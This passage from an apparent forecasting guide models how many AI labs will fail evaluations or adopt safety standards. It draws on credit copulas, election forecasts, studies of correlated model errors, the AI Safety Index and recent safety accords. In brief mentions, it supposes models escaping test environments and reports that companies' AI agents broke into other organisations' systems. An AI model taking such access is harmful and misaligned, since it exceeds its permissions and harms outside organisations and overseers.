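The formula assumes an infinitely large portfolio. Van der Burgt simulated portfolios of 2 to 2,000 borrowers and found that a correction for size matters only below about 100. Almost every list of AI labs is that small, so forecasters should do the full sum over counts instead of using the formula.

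Li's version spread through the market for collateralized debt obligations, which pool many companies' debts and sell the losses in slices. The buyer of the 6–9% slice, for example, pays only when losses pass 6% of the pool. The value of a slice depends on the chance that many companies default together, which is much like the chance that at least five labs fail. Correlation also affects the value of a contract that pays if at least one company defaults. Li valued a promise to pay a dollar if any of five companies defaulted within two years at 58 cents assuming the companies were independent, and at 16 cents assuming they always defaulted together.

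A standard pool held 125 companies, which makes 7,750 pairs. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) describes how traders gave every pair the same correlation and chose its value to reproduce the market price of a slice. The 3–6% and 6–9% slices of one pool needed different values, although the companies in them were the same. So no single correlation in a normal copula could reproduce the shape of the distribution that market prices implied.

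After the 2008 crash, Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) made Li's formula famous as the one that "killed Wall Street" and argued that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Two replies disputed the blame. Brigo and colleagues pointed out that they and others had published those warnings by 2006. Models that fitted every slice at once were already showing clusters of joint default far out in the tail before the crisis. Brigo and colleagues also attributed much of the trouble with mortgages to bad data, citing one offering document that listed over 2% of the properties as of unknown type. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) blamed weak incentives to check borrowers, among other causes, and called the charge against mathematics unjustified, but they also thought the copula model was too simple for its job.

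The replies come from specialists defending their own field, but they agree with the critics that a normal copula with one correlation was a poor guide to large joint losses. Falling lending standards matter just as much for a forecaster, because they raised many borrowers' chances of default together. Someone who took the individual probabilities from older loans and adjusted only the correlation would still have been wrong.

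The copula stayed in use even though other models fit better. Brigo and colleagues explain that those models described the pool's total loss but not its individual companies, so a trader could not see how news about one company affected the price. The beta-binomial has the same drawback for labs. If lab A publishes a poor test result, the model has no parameter for lab A that the forecaster can adjust.

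### The 2016 election forecasts

Election forecasters face the same problem, with states in place of labs. On the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, the *New York Times* 85%, HuffPost 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium about 99%. All four relied mainly on public polls. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how large polling errors could be and how strongly they would be correlated across states.

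FiveThirtyEight's state figures gave Donald Trump a 17% chance in Wisconsin, 21% in Michigan and 23% in Pennsylvania. He won all three, each by less than one percentage point. If the states had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been 0.8%. A latent-factor model with a hidden correlation of 0.5 gives 5%, and the highest chance consistent with the three figures is 17%. Pollsters in all three states were interviewing similar voters with similar methods, so a shared error was easy to imagine beforehand.

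The election result is much stronger evidence against 99% than against 71%, but one election cannot show that 71% was right, since events with a 29% or a 1% chance can both happen. It also shows that forecasters with nearly the same evidence about each unit can reach very different forecasts of the total because they make different assumptions about shared error.

### Choosing a construction

The best choice depends on what the forecaster knows.

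| What the forecaster has | Construction |
|---|---|
| One or two named events that would move many labs | Scenario mixture |
| A record of past counts for similar labs, but no clear causes | Beta-binomial |
| Different probabilities for each lab, and a general sense that they move together | Latent factor |
| Drivers that affect only some labs | Latent factor with groups |
| A scarce resource or direct rivalry | Conway-Maxwell-binomial, or a simulation of the scarcity |

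A forecaster can also combine scenarios with a latent factor, for example by adding a factor with a small r inside each scenario to cover drivers that the scenarios leave out. If two constructions fit the forecaster's knowledge equally well, running both is worthwhile. If they give different values for the figure used in the decision, that is a warning that p and ρ alone do not determine it.

Simulation avoids most of the algebra and makes these combinations easy. The following program handles unequal probabilities and groups:

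```
runs = 100000
set tally[0], tally[1], ..., tally[n] to 0

for each lab i:
    cutoff[i] = inverse_normal(1 - p[i])

repeat runs times:
    G = random_normal()
    for each group k:
        H[k] = random_normal()
    S = 0
    for each lab i:
        luck = random_normal()
        score = sqrt(g)*G + sqrt(h)*H[group[i]] + sqrt(1-g-h)*luck
        if score > cutoff[i]:
            S = S + 1
    tally[S] = tally[S] + 1

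divide every tally by runs
```

In a scenario mixture, each run starts by drawing a scenario and uses that scenario's probabilities to set the cut-offs. In a beta-binomial, each run draws one probability from the beta distribution, and every lab fails with that probability.

Simulating imitation between labs takes an extra step. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* similarly adds contagion on top of a shared factor. The program first draws which labs sign a code unprompted, then gives each of the others a chance to copy them. Because copying makes signing more likely, the forecaster must lower the starting probabilities until each lab signs in a share of runs equal to its individual probability.

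The program can be tested by setting every probability to 20%, g to 0.507 and h to 0 for the ten labs. About 39% of runs should have no failures, 16% should have five or more, and 0.9% should have ten. With g at 0, h at 0.507 and two groups of five, those figures should be about 27%, 11% and 0.06%. With 100,000 runs, the typical random error is about 0.15 percentage points on a probability near 39% and 0.03 points on one near 0.9%. The average count should match the sum of the ten individual probabilities to within about 0.02.

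## Forecasting how many will fail an evaluation

Researchers have measured how often AI models get the same questions wrong, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of how strongly labs' failures are linked. But two models can miss the same questions without both failing the test, so a forecaster has to work out how errors on single questions affect the chance of falling below a pass mark.

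### Models that get the same questions wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon fail independently, which a forecaster needs to know to predict how many will fail. For each item in eleven datasets of text, faces and speech, it counted how many of the three systems chosen for that task were wrong. It then compared these counts with the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes how many would be wrong if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, the three systems were more likely to all be wrong, and also more likely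 to all be right, than if their errors had been independent.

Toups and colleagues also tried a scenario mixture of hard and easy items. To fit the data, about a quarter of the items had to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as the average. A separate test on images of skin lesions gives some support to the idea that differences in difficulty make the models' results correlated. When two dermatologists had both judged an image correctly, the models' results matched what independence would predict. When both had been wrong, the models tended to succeed or fail together.

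Improvement did little to reduce the shared failures. When one system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its gains were on items that both rivals had failed, although those items made up 27% of the ones it could have improved on.

Newer language models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. All 15 were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on 5. If the models had the same accuracies but independent errors, all 15 would have been right on about 3 questions, and there would almost certainly have been no question that all of them got wrong.

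In these tallies, the number of models that answered a question correctly had a variance of at least 11.7, compared with the 2.7 expected if the models' outcomes were independent. With 15 models, that implies an average pairwise correlation of at least (11.7/2.7 − 1)/14 = 0.24 between their right/wrong outcomes.

Part of this correlation came from the test itself. Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete option instead.

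### The same wrong answer

Another way to measure shared errors is to see how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

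Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature added to the agreement rate:

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Same base architecture | Not available | 8 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. Manrique and colleagues similarly found that models clustered by capability rather than company. They also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

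A small exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also supports this. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with each of two Anthropic Claude models. On science questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 67% of the time in one comparison and 71% in the other, about twice the rate expected by chance. A third comparison, with the largest Claude model, was inconclusive because it had only 12 shared errors.

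These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so none of them is a value of ρ. The number of failures depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, not on which wrong answer it chooses. Suppose two models each miss 20% of questions independently, but every question has one tempting wrong option that they always choose when they miss it. They would agree on 100% of their shared errors, but the correlation between their right/wrong outcomes would be zero.

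Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that does produce a count. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

Knowing which models are likely to fail together would help with this forecast. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared every pair of models with a file-compression program, since two texts that compress much better together than apart share patterns. They removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared, then checked whether pairs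 whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

Models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after controlling for the models' capability and how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even very different models shared more errors than expected by chance. The method might help a forecaster rank pairs of models by dependence, but it cannot provide a value for ρ, because its measure of shared failure combines how often two models are both wrong with how often they choose the same wrong answer.

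### From single questions to a pass mark

Suppose two models take a 100-question test with a pass mark of 70. If both miss the same 20 questions, their errors are perfectly correlated, but both score 80 and pass. If each instead misses 25 questions with no overlap, their errors are negatively correlated and both score 75. But if the evaluator has not yet decided whether the pass mark will be 70 or 80, the models will either both pass or both fail, so the correlation between those outcomes is 1.

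The Colombian results show how much a pass mark can matter. Manrique and colleagues did not set one, but their accuracy figures give the number of models that would have failed at each level:

| Pass mark | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models failing, out of 15 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

If 5 models score below 70% and 10 score below 80%, a forecaster who knows every model's exact accuracy still can't tell whether 5 or 10 will fail without knowing whether the pass mark is 70% or 80%.

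In most forecasts, shared errors and an uncertain pass mark both contribute. The latent-factor model can combine them, because a model's score minus the pass mark works as its hidden score. Three things make that margin uncertain:

- The evaluator draws the questions from a larger bank, and some draws suit a model better than others. Call the standard deviation from this source d.
- The forecaster is unsure how good each lab's model is. If this uncertainty is separate for each lab, call its standard deviation a.
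- The forecaster is unsure where the pass mark will be. This affects every lab equally, with standard deviation m.

If c is the correlation between two models' errors on a randomly drawn question, the luck of the draw has the same correlation c in their total scores. The hidden correlation between two labs is then

r = (c × d² + m²) / (d² + a² + m²).

For example, suppose the forecaster expects each of the ten labs' models to score about 80 on a 100-question test. The draw of questions gives d = √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Let a and m both be 5 points, and let c be 0.5. Then r = (8 + 25)/(16 + 25 + 25) = 0.5. The next table shows what each source contributes when the average pass mark gives every lab a 20% chance of failing.

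| | Errors on questions independent | Errors on questions correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark known | ρ = 0, standard deviation of the count 1.3 | ρ = 0.10, standard deviation 1.8 |
| Pass mark uncertain | ρ = 0.21, standard deviation 2.2 | ρ = 0.29, standard deviation 2.4 |

If the pass mark is known, a correlation of 0.5 between errors on single questions produces a correlation of only 0.10 between failures. On a 1,000-question test it would produce about 0.01, because a longer test averages out the luck in which questions are asked. The correlation caused by an uncertain pass mark does not shrink in this way, because adding questions does not make the pass mark easier to predict.

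Shared weaknesses can still matter on a long test if the forecaster doesn't know what it will contain. For example, the evaluator might double the share of questions that every model finds hard, which could lower all the scores together. The forecaster should treat this possibility like an uncertain pass mark and include it in m.

Some tests fail a model for a single forbidden answer instead of averaging many answers. Suppose a test consists of 20 attempts to make a model misbehave, each with a 1.1% chance of success, so that a model has a 20% chance of failing. If success on any given attempt has a correlation of 0.5 between two models, their failures on the whole test have a correlation of 0.47, because one shared weakness is enough to fail both. Before using research on correlated errors, a forecaster should therefore find out whether the evaluator averages many answers or looks for one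 bad one.

### The AI Safety Index

Some evaluations use a panel's judgement to grade companies instead of models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, graded nine AI companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether they test models for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company in up to six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

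The index uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. All the overall grades in the last three editions are consistent with a rule that a company needs at least 0.7, the value of a D−, to avoid an F. The table combines the July 2026 scores with those from the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
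|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |
| **Companies failing** | **2 of 7** | **0 of 8** | **3 of 9** |

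Three counts are far too few for a useful estimate of ρ, but the scores contain more information. Only companies outside the top three have come close to an F. Between July and December 2025, the scores of the four such companies that appeared in both editions rose by an average of 0.28. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of five such companies fell by an average of 0.24. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.33 around these averages.

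Scores may have moved together because the reviewers became more lenient and then stricter. The panel had six members in July 2025, eight in December and seven in July 2026. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every area. If all seven reviewers graded every area and one were replaced by someone a full grade stricter, a company's score would fall by about 0.14, or by less if it already had Fs. In governance and accountability, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all dropped from a D in December to an F in July 2026.

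The top three companies' scores barely fell in July 2026 and Meta's rose, so strictness does not explain all the changes in scores. Meta had started answering the institute's survey, and xAI had stopped. The July edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use.

The rise in late 2025 came almost entirely from two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The July 2025 edition had warned that its indicators relied on self-governance practices that are less common in China. In December, the reviewers gave credit for practices that Chinese regulation requires. All three Chinese companies' scores then fell in July 2026. The reviewers' view of Chinese regulation may therefore move these companies' scores together without affecting the others.

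### A forecast for the next edition

The index appears twice a year, so the next edition would be due around December 2026. A simple forecast for the same nine companies can use three scenarios for how strict the reviewers are. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they are as strict as in July 2026, a 30% chance that they are stricter and lower every score by 0.25, and a 30% chance that they are more lenient and raise every score by 0.25. The 0.25 shift is close to the two average changes above, but the probabilities are a judgement.

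Within each scenario, we assume that each company's score also changes for its own reasons, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.33. For example, Z.ai scored 0.88. If strictness does not change, Z.ai gets an F when its score falls by more than 0.18, or 0.55 standard deviations. The chance of that is 29%.

| Chance of an F | Stricter panel | Same strictness | More lenient panel | Weighted average |
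|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 64% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 76% | 48% | 72% |
| xAI | 82% | 56% | 27% | 55% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| Z.ai | 58% | 29% | 10% | 32% |
| Meta | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 5% |
| **Expected count** | **4.0** | **2.8** | **1.6** | **2.8** |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have almost no chance of an F under these assumptions. The first row of the next table treats the companies as independent. The second row uses the same individual probabilities, but comes from running the recursion within each scenario and averaging the results.

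| Companies failing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 8.8% | 28.3% | 37.0% | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Shared strictness | 3.6% | 14.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 11.0% |

The most likely number of failures is three in both cases, but shared strictness makes zero failures four times as likely and more than doubles the chance of five or more. The effect is smaller than in many of the ten-lab examples because the companies' scores differ so much. A stricter panel would most affect Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, since Mistral would probably fail anyway and Google DeepMind would pass.

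The expected count depends on the starting scores. The forecast assumes that July's scores are the best guide, but low scores have tended to fluctuate. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. If the forecast instead starts from each company's average over the last two editions, with Mistral's only score used unchanged, the expected count drops from 2.8 to 2.2. Two rounds of changes are too few to show which starting point is better, so an expected count of about 2.5 is a reasonable compromise.

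The roster may also change. DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models when the institute chose companies for the July edition, and the institute said it would keep the company for one more edition. DeepSeek released a stronger model, V4, after that choice. If the institute drops DeepSeek anyway, the expected count in the main forecast falls from 2.8 to 2.1 without any company improving. A new entrant could raise it again, as Mistral's arrival did in July.

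### When several labs share a faulty test

The unanswerable questions in the Colombian test show how an evaluator's mistake can make every model fail at once. Mistakes in running a test can have the same effect. Suppose a question asks how many of ten labs will disclose that one of their models got out of a test environment and into another organisation's computer systems. Six of the labs use the same outside evaluator, and there is a 10% chance that it has misconfigured the environment. If it has, each of the six labs has a 50% chance of an incident. For simplicity, assume that incidents have no other cause.

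Before any news, each of the six labs that use the evaluator has a 5% chance of having had an incident. If lab A discloses one and traces it to the evaluator's configuration, that chance rises to 50% for each of the other five. The chance stays the same for the four labs that don't use the evaluator.

Lab A's disclosure can also change what other labs look for. A lab may not know about an incident until someone checks its old test records. Suppose each affected lab has a 30% chance of finding its incident without prompting, and always discloses what it finds. If one lab's disclosure leads all the others to check their records and find any incidents, the count changes considerably. The figures in the table assume that the evaluator made the mistake.

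| | Labs search separately | First disclosure prompts the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lab discloses | 62% | 62% |
| Three or more disclose | 5% | 48% |
| Expected number of disclosures | 0.9 | 2.1 |

When one lab's disclosure can prompt others, the chance of a first disclosure does not change, but a cluster of disclosures becomes about ten times as likely. Like other forms of imitation, this prompting also raises each lab's own probability of disclosing.

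The number of disclosures also depends on the labs' willingness to report. The Future of Life Institute similarly says of its index that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. In the example, a count of zero could mean that the evaluator made no mistake, that no model got out, or that nobody checked.

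## Forecasting how many will adopt a standard

Labs choose whether to sign a code or publish a safety policy, whereas they don't choose to fail an evaluation. They often decide by a government deadline, knowing what some of their rivals have done. Adoptions, like those counted in RyanBeck's question on the G7 code, therefore tend to cluster, because many labs sign at once for a deadline or ceremony and some wait for a rival to go first. A few firm holdouts can keep the count below the total number of labs, however popular the standard becomes.

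### Six labs and a signing event

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government will hold a ceremony at which six labs can sign a safety standard. If it does, each lab has a 90% chance of signing. If it doesn't, each lab has a 5% chance of signing. This is a scenario mixture. Each lab's overall probability of signing is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%, so the expected number of signatories is 6 × 0.305 = 1.83.

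| Signatures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain ceremony | 51.5% | 16.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Independent labs at 30.5% | 11.3% | 29.7% | 32.6% | 19.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

Two signatures is the most likely result if the labs decide independently, and one of the least likely if their decisions depend on the ceremony. In the ceremony case, the pairwise correlation between labs is 0.72, and all six signing is about 200 times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

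About 94% of the variance in the count comes from not knowing whether the ceremony will happen. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study the government's plans before studying the labs. If lab A announces it will sign, the chance of a ceremony rises from 30% to 89%, and each remaining lab's chance of signing rises to 80%.

A single holdout rules out unanimous adoption but usually has little effect on the chance of reaching a lower threshold. If the forecaster learns that lab F never signs outside standards, the chance that all six labs sign drops from 16% to zero, but the chance that at least four sign drops only from 29.5% to 27.6%.

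### When each lab waits for the others

Labs can also sign in clusters without a ceremony. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of crowds in which each person joins once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's *threshold*. A lab with a threshold of 0 signs a standard without waiting for others, and one with a threshold of 3 signs once three others have.

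| Thresholds of labs A to F | What happens | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | A signs, then B, then C, and so on to F | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | A signs and nobody follows | 1 |
| 0, 1, never, 3, 4, 5 | A and B sign, and D waits for a third | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, never | Everyone but F signs | 5 |

Only lab B changes between the first row and the second, and only slightly, but the count falls from six to one. A forecaster who gives those two rows even odds expects 3.5 signatures on average, although the count can only be one or six. Granovetter's main point was that two groups with nearly the same preferences can end up behaving very differently. A low count therefore doesn't show that most labs dislike a standard. The last two rows show that a refusal lowers the count more when other labs are waiting for that lab's signature.

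Forecasters rarely know each lab's threshold, the number of other labs that must sign before it will. Suppose there are six labs, and each one's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5 or "never", independently of the others. Of the 7⁶ = 117,649 equally likely combinations, 40% lead to no signatures and 14% to all six, while each count from two to five has a chance of between 6% and 10%. The expected count is 2.0. If the labs instead decided independently with the same expected count, the chance of no signatures would be 9% and the chance of six would be 0.1%. Imitation alone can therefore make both extremes more likely, even when the labs' thresholds are independent.

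Signing dates help distinguish labs that sign a standard on the same day at a ceremony from labs that imitate one another, because an imitator needs time to notice what another lab has done. The dates are less useful when there is a deadline, because imitators must also sign before it passes. Private talks before a ceremony can also hide which lab agreed first.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

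Twenty companies pledged to publish safety policies, sixteen of them together at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company then had to write its own policy, and only twelve had published one by December 2025. A forecaster who assumed every company would keep its pledge would have expected twenty.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had pledged but not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. (Two of the twenty pledgers are in neither this group nor the twelve that had published.) Among the other eighteen, nine of the ten American companies had published a policy, but none of the three Chinese companies had. Companies in the same country may face similar pressure from government, customers and the press. The American group also includes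 most of the largest developers, so size could also explain the pattern.

In the pledge, companies promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline cannot explain all twelve policies, because METR dates the first one to September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and xAI released its final version in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

METR found that all twelve policies cover deployment safeguards, accountability and how the company will update the policy, and eleven cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This similarity could be a sign of imitation, but the policies might have looked alike even without copying, because the companies had agreed in Seoul on much of what a policy should contain. The best explanation for the count is that a common event led the companies to make their pledges,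 and each then decided separately whether to keep its own.

The figure of twelve is for the end of 2025. The number for December 2026 is probably at least as high, because laws now require some companies to have a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code requires signatories to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed that code, so it could have a framework that it has shared with regulators but not published. A question about "published" frameworks would not count it.

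Imitation can also weaken standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards slip together. In Granovetter's terms, each company would have a threshold for loosening its policy, and one company loosening its policy could lead others to do the same.

### Signatures on the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised a public list of signatories on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for these companies began. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported 26 signatories on that day. Successive copies of the European Commission's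 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) show later developments.

| Date of the list | Signatories to the whole code |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 |

In addition, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and appears separately on every list.

The deadline explains well why twenty-six companies signed in about three weeks. Only three clearly new names appeared in the next thirteen months: Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and AI Studio Delta. (The company re-inventa also replaced Re-AuditIA, but this may just be a change of name.) If companies had signed whenever it suited them, the signatures would have been much more spread out.

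The order of announcements is consistent with labs imitating one another. About a week before the deadline, Kroet and Hess reported in *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?* that OpenAI and then Anthropic had said they would sign and that Microsoft probably would. Amazon and Google would not comment, and Meta had refused. Amazon and Google then signed. They may have been waiting for their rivals, or they may have decided long before and announced it late.

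All of these companies also had the same legal incentive to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may receive more requests for information. Google signed even though it warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, which suggests this incentive mattered more to Google than its opinion of the code.

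The fall from 28 to 21 is harder to explain. Eight names disappeared between 17 April and 1 August 2026: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a well-known AI developer. The European Commission gives no reason on the list. According to its FAQ, signatories can withdraw at any time, and only companies that provide general-purpose models, or might in future, can sign. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that did not qualify. Since they all left in the same period, just before most of the AI Act was due to apply, a single review of the list seems more likely than eight separate decisions, but confirming this would require the date and reason for each departure.

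A fixed roster would have avoided the problem. Six of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 had signed the whole code by August 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same six were still on the list in September 2026, although the open count had changed by a quarter.

The other large companies did not join Meta in refusing, and Meta did not refuse every EU standard. In 2026 the European Commission invited companies to sign a separate code on marking AI-generated content, with a deadline of 27 July for the first list, and it names Meta among the companies that signed. A forecaster should therefore ask what a holdout objected to before assuming that it will refuse the next standard.

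### Two ceremonies in six weeks

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee the process. All six signed at one event, which is the best explanation for the number of signatories.

The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir. They may have refused, or the White House may never have asked them. If they were never asked, the count reflects the host's choice of signatories, and a forecaster would have done better to study the guest list than each company's views on safety. The six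 may also have agreed on the text among themselves beforehand, in which case some could have joined only because others already had.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted another ceremony on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed a declaration on AI safety and security: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed in Washington. Google and Meta had signed in Washington but did not sign in Paris.

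This suggests that the host matters as well as the event. All six companies that signed in Washington are American, while seven of the ten that signed in Paris also appear on the EU code's list. The US government joined the Paris discussions but did not sign, which may have influenced some American companies. Several still signed, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The two texts also differ, so the companies may instead have judged each one on its merits.

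According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could make future outcomes more correlated, because companies that draft a standard together are more likely to adopt it together.

### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's response

The clearest case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. In direct response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

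The companies acted on these pledges at different times. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

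The number of adopters therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question.

| What counts as adopting | Companies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leader publicly supports embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 5 |
| The company signed the accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | 6 |
| The company has an agreement with embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | At least 2 |
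| Evaluators have employee-level access | Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI | At least 1 |

The five in the first row come from an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites their leaders' posts. The letter sets a stricter standard than any in the table. Its signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic would need another evaluator, such as METR, to meet the letter's standard.

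Imitation explains OpenAI's pledge in September but may not explain the agreements in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Both companies had also recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The accord or the incidents might have led OpenAI to bring in evaluators even if Anthropic had never made its promise.

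How the other four signatories act could help show whether the accord or imitation is the main cause. If it is the accord, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia should bring in outside evaluators at about the same time, whether or not they find Anthropic's arrangement attractive. If it is imitation, the labs that compete most closely with Anthropic and OpenAI should bring them in first, on terms similar to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

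A limited supply of evaluators may slow adoption of the standard. METR already works with both companies, and Apollo Research is assigning six people to OpenAI for four months. If only a few organisations can do this work, each new agreement leaves less capacity for the next lab. That would partly offset the positive correlation that comes from labs imitating each other.

### A forecast for the next declaration

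Suppose a question asks how many of the twelve companies with published policies will sign a new joint safety declaration before July 2027. Each company has had three earlier opportunities to sign something similar: the EU code and the two ceremonies. One simple way to estimate the probability that a company will sign is to add half a signature to its total and divide by four, one more than the number of opportunities. The estimate is then below 100% for a company that signed all three and above zero for one that signed none.

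| Company | EU code | White House | Paris | Chance of signing at the next ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.5% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 62.5% |
| Microsoft, Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | 62.5% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 37.5% |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | No | 37.5% |
| xAI | One chapter | Yes | No | 37.5% |
| G42, Magic, Naver | No | No | No | 12.5% |
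| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **4** | **5.5 expected** |

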